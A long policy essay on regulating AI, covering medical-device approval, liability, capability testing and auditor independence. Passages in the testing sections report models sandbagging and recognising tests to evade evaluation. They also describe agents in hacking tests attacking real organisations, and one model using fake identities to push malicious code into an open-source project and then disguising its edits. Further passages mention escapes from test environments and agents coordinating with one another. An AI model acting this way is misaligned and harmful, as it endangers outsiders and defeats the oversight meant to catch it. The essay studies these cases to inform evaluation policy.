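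Rules about uses can be crude too. A law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" would treat a program that reads scanned forms the same as one that rejects claims. Narayanan and Kapoor think risk may vary far more between tasks in one industry than between industries. They also support some duties for developers, including transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so they have a good deal in common with supporters of disclosure laws.

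### Fast models and slow institutions

The argument is compatible with rapid AI progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan regular tests to detect it. So far they see AI improving rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, with a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended work. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents wrote.

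People and organisations change more slowly than models, and Kapoor and colleagues expect that slower pace to determine how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster too. They criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their case depends on reform, because oversight of uses can be only as good as the agencies that do it.

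Slow adoption gives a regulator time to examine a new medical product, but it does not hold back attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their defense against attackers is resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

To make computer networks more resilient, advocates of overseeing uses would have experts use AI to probe the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and would pay people who report flaws. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic biological material, track access to dangerous substances and ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help. These checks test the target instead of the model. If a hospital's network withstands a mock attack, its managers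 learn something useful about their defences, whichever model a real attacker might use.

*AI as Normal Technology* favours competition among developers and the open release of models, so that defenders everywhere can use them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if AI became far more capable than people, these policies might make it harder to control. They therefore recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

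### One medical device from claim to monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long judged products by their intended use. DermaSensor, for example, is a handheld device that shines white light on the skin and uses an algorithm to analyse the reflected light. It then displays "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". Innolitics' *DEN230008*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes how the agency assessed the device.

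The manufacturer applied in February 2023 with a narrow claim. The device would help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient to a dermatologist. It was only for patients aged 40 or over with a lesion that already looked suspicious. Doctors were not to use it to screen healthy skin or confirm a diagnosis. The instructions also ruled out parts of the body where the company had not tested it, such as the palms, the soles and under the nails.

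The main study covered 1,005 patients at 22 clinics in the United States and Australia. Biopsies found that 224 of their 1,579 suspicious lesions were malignant. DermaSensor, the manufacturer, reported that the device flagged 95.5% of the malignant lesions (its sensitivity), compared with 83.0% for the doctors in the study. The device cleared only 20.7% of the benign lesions (its specificity). It therefore flagged 214 malignant lesions and missed 10, but it also flagged about 1,075 of the 1,355 benign ones. About one in six flagged lesions was malignant, as was about one in 29 cleared lesions.

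The FDA accepted many false alarms because finding a cancer does more good than an unnecessary referral does harm. Officials could weigh the two errors because they knew the consequences of each. The private assessors in the FRONTIER Act would have to weigh all of a general model's benefits against its catastrophic risks without that knowledge. Even a product with a single purpose can be useless if it raises too many false alarms. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* reports that MelaFind, an earlier skin cancer device, had a specificity of 10% and caused unnecessary biopsies, and that its maker discontinued it.

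DermaSensor went on sale with a known gap in its evidence on darker skin. Only 11 of the 1,067 people in its training data were recorded as having one of the two darkest of six skin types, though the skin type of another 367 was unknown. Under its label, doctors should rely mainly on their own concern when deciding whether to refer darker-skinned patients with suspicious pigmented lesions. When the FDA authorised the device in January 2024, it required the company to do more clinical testing after launch, as The Hospitalist reported. FDA advisers had warned in 2022 that companies might lose the motivation to collect data from darker-skinned patients once their products were on the market.

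An authorisation of this kind also sets a standard for competitors. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised DeepView AI, which helps doctors assess burns, and listed requirements for every later device of the same type. Manufacturers must test the device on patients with different risk factors and show that doctors assess wounds more accurately with it than without it. They must also print its accuracy and limitations on the label and report injuries and other adverse events. The agency can also relax its requirements. In an order that took effect in April, the FDA (2026) moved certain melanoma detectors from its highest risk class to the one below.

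Accuracy does not guarantee that patients benefit. If dermatologists have no free appointments, for instance, extra referrals may only lengthen the queue. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarises a study of 1,357 authorised AI devices, only three of which had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

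Monitoring is beginning to catch up. In August ECRI (2026), a patient-safety charity, expanded its reporting network to collect and investigate AI errors in patient care. In December it announced that the FDA had hired it to track how AI devices perform in real use. Hospitals will supply 12 months of data, ECRI will test some devices in its laboratory, and a public website will show the results, according to 康 (2026) in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*.

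The method is harder to apply to a medical chatbot, which patients can ask about any disease. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for advice on devices that use generative AI. It proposed judging them by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A tool that gives patients information would rank lower than one that can order treatment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the idea but warned that a badly calibrated version could delay patients' access to useful tools. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 responses, and their advice varied widely.

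Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that teaching hospitals build for their own use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks these systems should be regulated, but not under the same rules as commercial devices. His proposal is a practical example of the institutional reform that Kapoor and colleagues have in mind.

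### Liability and insurance

A regulator usually examines a product before it is sold, and a court does so after someone has been hurt. The prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful even where no regulator has written a rule. A lawsuit can also uncover facts a company never disclosed, because the injured person's lawyers can demand internal documents and question staff under oath.

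American courts have started to apply this body of law to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to continue her lawsuit against Character.AI, which offers AI companions, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge let her argue that the app was a defective product. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Settlements compensate families, but they give other companies and the public little new information about what counts as safe.

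Insurance can make the checking happen earlier. Suppose a hospital has a 2% chance each year of facing a $10 million claim over an AI error. Its insurer should expect to pay an average of $200,000 a year. If a second reading by a doctor would halve the risk, the insurer could offer a discount to hospitals that prove they do this. But an insurer can also refuse to cover the risk, and then it has no reason to check its customers' AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover.

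Insurers set prices from past losses, but there is no record of losses from AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk are therefore personal judgements, which can differ by orders of magnitude. They consider liability better suited to AI than assessing risks in advance, but note that the cause of a harm is often unclear and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. In the phishing case, a court would have to divide the blame between the criminal, the developer and an employer with poor email filters.

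Liability is weakest against the largest harms. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the damage it causes. A company worth $100 billion cannot pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and it faces the same threat of bankruptcy whether the damage is ten times its value or a hundred times.

### The objection from political control

Kapoor and Narayanan also oppose strict control of models because of the power it would give officials. In their May 2026 essay, they describe a government intervention as "extraordinary" and harder to justify if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking.

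Kapoor and Narayanan expect such controls to grow. Officials who want to keep a dangerous capability from spreading cannot control only the leading companies, because others soon catch up. Officials would also have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, and might eventually limit where researchers can work. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. As a recent warning, they cite the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

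Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that licensing would leave fewer companies able to build advanced models, and that only those companies' researchers would have the access needed to study the models closely. Many products would then depend on the same few models, so an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it in all of those products. They compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

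Political control is a real danger, but officials can exercise it without a licensing law. Under existing powers, they designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and later used export controls to force its newest models off the market. A statute with published criteria and prompt court review, as ARI proposes, might restrain them more than current arrangements do. It would still give government a lasting say over what companies and researchers may release, and Kapoor and Narayanan are right to ask supporters where that power would end.

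### Attacks that no sector regulator can approve

The main objection to overseeing uses is that a general model has no single use to approve. The FDA could examine DermaSensor because the manufacturer said what it was for. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them. The thief would not seek the banking regulator's approval, so the regulator may learn of the model's ability only after an attack. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, adds that models can develop dangerous abilities that even their developers did not expect. He thinks this may justify stopping companies from selling some products.

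The break-ins of summer 2026 strengthen the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that organisations would give an AI system important work only after it had behaved well in less important settings, and would shut down one that misbehaved. But the models broke into other organisations' computers during tests, before anyone had put them to a use that a sector regulator could have examined.

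In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controlling models gains at most a few months, because open-weight models soon match the leading ones. The AI Security Institute's tests support this argument, since the open models it examined were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan add that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did because they had better access to their own systems. Even the intrusion at Hugging Face partly fits this account, because the target's defences worked sooner than the developer's oversight.

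Some people accept this policy while rejecting the premise that AI is like earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, from May 2026, says that AI's gradual effects don't imply it is normal. But it argues that slowing down defenders while adversaries speed up would be especially dangerous if AI is exceptionally powerful.

The reply is more convincing for hacking than for biology, which has no equivalent of a quick software patch. Screening orders for dangerous material works only if suppliers everywhere do it. A few months can also be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves regard voluntary testing before release as a modest measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They disagree with supporters of government testing mainly about which task deserves most of the effort and money.

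Defenders also need to be able to use the time. Hugging Face is a technology company with security experts, but many schools and small hospitals have none. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that America's critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it from the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many public bodies to pass laws, find money and work together, and that the federal government is not known for doing this well. Private money may help. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the foundation promises to direct significant resources to the cyber defences of organisations that cannot afford their own.

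## What tests can and cannot show about a model

Supporters of licensing need tests that can show a model is safe enough to release. Supporters of voluntary testing need less, because a test is useful to them whenever it finds a danger that someone can fix. People who would rather oversee how models are used doubt that anyone can learn much about safety by examining a model on its own. These disagreements depend partly on how much a test result reveals about what a model can do, and the tests of 2026 provide some evidence on that question.

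### How a capability test works

In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the institute described its hardest hacking test so far.

Evaluators begin by choosing a threat, in this case an attacker who gives a model a general goal and leaves it to break into a company's network without further help. They cannot test this on a real company, so they build a simulated network, called a cyber range. The range used here, Zero Energy, represents the office systems of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak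 route planted for models to find, so a model had to discover its own way through.

Evaluators need a model that will attempt the tasks. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a cyber range from 10 to 13 November, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. It also tested two older OpenAI models on the same range.

The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best possible performance. Evaluators write the model's instructions, connect it to software tools and decide how long it may work. They often set this limit in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. If they do this work badly, a low score may reflect their own skill more than the model's.

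GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

A score means little without a comparison. AISI could compare the three models with one another, but it is harder to say how a person would have done. Some news coverage compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months of human work on the range. But that work went into building the test rather than passing it, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

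Finally, someone has to judge the result against a threshold. OpenAI's highest rating for hacking ability is "Critical". One criterion is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's decision to give GPT-6.2 Astra that rating.

AISI's test had flaws that affect how its results should be interpreted. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details but in effect started with a foothold inside the network. No security team was watching and responding. The test network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The results are strong evidence that the models can work their way through a fairly secure network once they have a foothold, but much weaker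 evidence that they could get in from outside or hide from a competent security team. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting inside the network and starting outside it separately.

### Ranking Kimi K3

A test can also show how a model compares with its rivals. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test that did this for Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment came out a week after the model's launch and a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights.

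The evaluators first used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into an attack. The early stages include crashing the software, and at the last stage the attacker can run any code. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. If the evaluators had counted only complete attacks, Kimi K3 would have scored zero, and they would not have known how close it came.

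They then used The Last Ones, an older AISI range with a planted attack route of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the evaluators could run only a few tests on it, and its overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. Each 400 points on that score's scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance on a task, a model 400 points above it has a chance of about 91%.

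Evaluators sometimes convert scores into months behind the frontier, which legislators can use more easily. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, about eight months behind across a range of subjects, while AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability. Both figures can be right because they cover different skills, but a law covering every model within six months of the best would have to specify which tests count.

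### Software tasks, expert attackers and human trials

ExploitBench and the two ranges are automated tests, run and scored by computers, so evaluators can repeat them many times and compare models fairly. The simplest kind in cyber security is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. AISI built the ranges because such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. Automated tests work best when success is easy to recognise. A computer can confirm that a model found a hidden file more easily than it can judge whether a model's advice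 would help someone grow a virus.

Expert red-teamers can notice a dangerous answer that no one thought to include in a benchmark, and are good at finding ways around safeguards. Their results are harder to compare than benchmark scores. If one team breaks a model's safeguards in two hours and another fails in two days, the difference may be due to the teams.

Controlled trials come closest to testing whether a model would help people do more harm with biological weapons. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups, give both the same harmless laboratory task, and let only one group use the model. If that group does better, the model probably helped.

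These trials have to be large to detect anything less than a dramatic effect. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with an internet search alone and 20% succeed with the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling, researchers need about 200 people in each group. With 30 in each group, they would expect three successes without the model and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recruiting and supervising 400 people may take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. That may be one reason developers could not settle the question for the models they released in 2025.

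### What sixty failures prove

A model fails a safety test when it shows the dangerous ability it is being tested for, and passes when it does not. A fail proves much more than a pass.

Suppose evaluators ask a model to carry out an attack 60 times and it never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. A model with a 5% success rate would therefore have a 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, chance of failing every time. The evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 5%. A shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide three by the number of tries.

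An attacker with a 5% success rate can keep trying, and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy was $168, and at that price 100 tries would cost about $17,000. A real company might notice the first few failures and lock the attacker out, which could not happen in a range without defenders. But the attacker could also try 100 companies once each.

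Evaluators can tighten the limit by running more tests. To show that a success rate is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 failures in a row, which at the same cost per run would come to about $500,000 for one kind of attack. A government could afford that, but that many runs would not be feasible for a trial in which people do laboratory work for weeks.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which shows how much a test result can depend on luck. If the model's true success rate was 10%, it had a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, and the evaluators would then have reported that it could not complete it. One success in ten means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to about 45%.

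The success still proved that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it access, and further failures would not undo that proof. Failures alone can only put an upper limit on the success rate, and that limit holds only for the instructions, tools and working time that the evaluators chose. The formula assumes that the evaluators' attempts resemble an attacker's. If they wrote poor instructions, 6,000 failures would show little more than 60 about what an attacker could do with the model.

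### When a model scores below its ability

A model's score can depend on how many tokens the evaluators allow it to use. In AISI's April test, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. The model was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A hostile government trying to break into a valuable target could pay for more tokens than AISI allowed.

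Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had become stuck in the parts of the range that imitate ordinary IT systems. An official who saw only the score might have wrongly taken it as evidence that the model posed little threat to power stations. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are also inconclusive. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

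Evaluators can work on poor elicitation, but it is harder to deal with models that behave differently when they recognize a test. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that does so could refuse dangerous requests during an evaluation and grant them afterwards. It could also sandbag, which means doing a dangerous task badly on purpose. An evaluator cannot tell from a low score alone whether a model was unable to do the task or held back.

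Repeating a test protects evaluators against bad luck but not against a model that holds back, because the model may do so in all 60 runs. The formula would then give a confident limit that was wrong. Experiments have shown that this can happen, but not how often it affects the tests governments rely on. That uncertainty would be serious under a law that let developers sell any model with a low score. It matters less to a government that uses tests to look for flaws, because any flaw the tests find is real, whatever else the model concealed.

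### How long a result lasts

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI measures length by how long a task takes a person. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The change raises the estimated growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

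A test result can also go out of date while the company continues to sell a model under the same name. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI examined a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, a month after its first test. The new version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as many as before, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. By the middle of May, a certificate issued in April for "Mythos Preview" would have described a noticeably weaker system than the new version. A model can also become more dangerous without any change by its developer, since users can give it better tools or let it work for longer.

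Tests also become less informative as models improve. No model had finished The Last Ones before April, but by July four publicly available closed models and Kimi K3 had. AISI built Zero Energy to stay difficult for longer, but two models solved it the first time the institute used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, in a post that Constantin quotes. Once two models solve a range every time, the success rate no longer shows which is better, although AISI could still compare their speed and cost. AISI therefore calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9.

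No model could complete the test The Last Ones in March 2026. If Congress had named it in a law passed that month, the law would have been tied within months to a test that no longer separated the leading models.

### Best performance and reliable performance

Evaluators test for dangerous abilities by looking for a model's best performance, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. For a hospital that relies on a model to read prescriptions, the model's worst performance matters more. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between best and worst performance on easy questions.

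Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and tested 18 models. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers counted a group as correct only if the model answered consistently correctly across repeated tries and all four variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Across the 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

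Some of this gap follows from simple multiplication. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers chose starting questions that at least one model in a panel of five had already got wrong, so the study does not show that models fail one easy question in 30 in ordinary use. It also covers only single questions, not long tasks with tools. Questions about pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

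A model's safeguards have to work reliably. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon. Its developer could honestly advertise that figure, yet someone who asked in 100 different ways would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, if each attempt were independent. A regulator would therefore need two thresholds, one for the most a model can do when someone wants it to cause harm and one for how often its safeguards fail.

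### Break-ins during tests

To measure a model's full ability, evaluators remove its safeguards, give it a hard goal and sometimes connect it to the internet. In the summer of 2026, several models tested under these conditions acted against people who had nothing to do with the tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

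In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it, and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

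AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its intended limits. But agents went outside the limits in some runs with correct instructions too, so the mistake does not fully explain what happened. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had been slow to reconsider.

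The incident also shows how easily a small test could miss this kind of misconduct. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in only one of its 35 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who ran it ten times would have a 75% chance of seeing no misconduct. The runs were also not all independent, although the usual statistics assume that they are. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

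The internet connection in AISI's test environment was already open, so its agents did not have to break out. The system that broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, by contrast, got in through a security loophole it had found, as Taylor recounts. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported in August that, according to the US firm Frontier Security, Kimi K3 had also escaped from a British government testing environment.

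Concern about test recognition usually focuses on models that behave well because they detect a test. A model could also attack real systems because it believes they are simulated. AISI could not establish how far its own agents had treated the internet as part of a fictional exercise, and called the evidence mixed.

The break-ins strengthen the case for testing, since they revealed conduct that nobody had expected and that customers might otherwise have been the first to see. They also mean that a law requiring more tests would create more chances for accidents unless it set rules for running them. AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had tightened internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and changed how it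 designs them. It could then resume most of its work. The pause lasted about two months, during which Britain learned less about new models' most dangerous skills.

Precautions that protect outsiders can make test results less realistic. AISI kept the internet off throughout the Zero Energy test, although a real attacker would have had access to it. Evaluators who take such precautions may underestimate the model, but a more realistic test would put outsiders in some danger.

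### How evaluators respond

Evaluators know about these problems, and many argue that careful practice can make tests good enough to act on. One remedy is a safety margin, which means that a developer or regulator acts when a model can complete part of a dangerous task instead of waiting until it can complete the whole task. Under this rule, Kimi K3's average of 17 steps out of 32 could have triggered precautions even if the model had never finished.

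It is hard to decide how wide to make the margin. Suppose a regulator acts when models can do hacking tasks a quarter as long as the ones it fears, so that task length must double twice more to reach the danger point. The regulator would have had 16 months to prepare based on AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time, but just over nine based on its February 2026 estimate. Margins work best when progress is steady, and the models of spring 2026 broke the trend. The problem is worse for biological weapons because there is no agreed scale for measuring how close models are to the danger point.

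Repeating tests updates results that have gone out of date. AISI's second test of Mythos Preview found a large improvement within a month. OpenAI reruns old attacks on its new models to check that previously found ways of bypassing safeguards no longer work, and it adds new automated attacks each time. This is a reasonable check for known weaknesses, but a model can resist every old attack and still be vulnerable to one that nobody has tried.

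Evaluators also ask for deeper access. The versions with reduced safeguards that developers give CAISI already help, and Taylor wants evaluators to work inside the companies while a model is still in development. He compares this with chipmaking, where measuring a silicon wafer at every stage, rather than only at the end, lets the manufacturer see which stage went wrong while it can still fix the problem. Continuous access would also help detect a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, because an evaluator inside the company could compare its official score with its daily work for the company's engineers. If the model regularly finds flaws in their software but fails an easier test, something is wrong with the test result.

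Monitoring after release can catch some of what the tests missed. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful hacking requests, runs separate programs that detect them, and reviews activity to find and stop abusers. It can also make GPT-6 Astra more cautious with users it has flagged as possibly high-risk. After an inconclusive test, a company with these controls can release a model more safely than one without them. But monitoring depends on the company running the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without being monitored. The test before release is then the developer's last chance to prevent harm, so it needs a wider safety margin.

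### What would justify a legal threshold

The evidence already supports a law that imposes duties when a model fails a test. Officials don't need a better theory of testing to require safeguards when GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into a secured network in 12 out of 12 attempts. Whether a law could rely on a passed test is a separate question, which governments could answer by experiment.

A government would set the tests, the working time and the level of capability that counts as dangerous in advance. Several teams would then examine the same models without sharing their methods. Some of the models would have been secretly trained by researchers to hide a skill. Over the following year, well-funded specialists with the newest tools would try to get every model that had passed to reach the dangerous level. There may be too few new frontier models in a year to make this informative, but older and open-weight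 models could be added.

Suppose the teams agreed in nearly every case and caught the models with hidden skills, and none of 60 models that passed crossed the line during the year. The same arithmetic would let a regulator say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of passes were wrong, at least for that danger and for models like those. Legislators would still have to decide whether 5% was low enough, and it might not be if a wrong pass could lead to a pandemic. If the teams often disagreed about the same model, or the specialists regularly got models that had passed to do dangerous work, a licensing official would have no good reason to treat a pass as proof of safety.

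## Whether the checkers can be independent and competent

A test result is useful only if the people who report it are honest and know how to run the test. AI auditing is too new to have much of a record on either point, but other industries have relied on outside checkers for decades. The best evidence on honesty comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

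### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required factories that were likely to pollute heavily to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. Each factory chose its auditor, agreed a price and paid the bill. The formal safeguards were strong. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, stopped firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped measurements.

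The trial covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- A lottery assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
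- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

If the engineers picked each reading independently, they would have had about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten readings that an auditor had falsified.

The researchers also rechecked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the true figure was 59%. They had reported almost three-quarters of factories as just below the limit, when only 19% were. Across all pollutants, they had falsely passed 29% of readings.

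Under the new system, false passes were 80% less common. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms. Factories responded by polluting less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, reports a 28% reduction. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*, from an organisation that supported the trial, adds that auditors now receive a set fee and experts recheck their work.

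The researchers tested the four changes together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If a lottery assigns auditors but nobody rechecks the readings, a factory can still bribe its auditor. If engineers recheck readings but factories choose their auditors, auditors still win business by being known as lenient.

Some of this would be hard to copy in AI. A second evaluator can rerun a hacking test, just as a second engineer can remeasure a chimney, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. The trial also drew on dozens of audit firms, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of those have worked for the developers.

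The lesson about incentives is more likely to carry over. Gujarat's auditors could lose their government certificates, yet they still gave clients the results the clients wanted. The FRONTIER Act also relies on licences while letting companies choose and pay their assessors. Its threat to revoke a licence could work better than Gujarat's did, because Gujarat's regulator barely read the audits it received. But officials would need the time and skill to check the assessors' work.

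### Andersen, Boeing and the French implants

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. An auditor who challenged Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk. Enron collapsed in December 2001, after hiding huge debts, and Andersen's staff destroyed documents about their work for Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost almost all its business.

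Financial independence was the safeguard that failed. In 2002 Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit public companies and investigates and fines auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly. Congress did not adopt this, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

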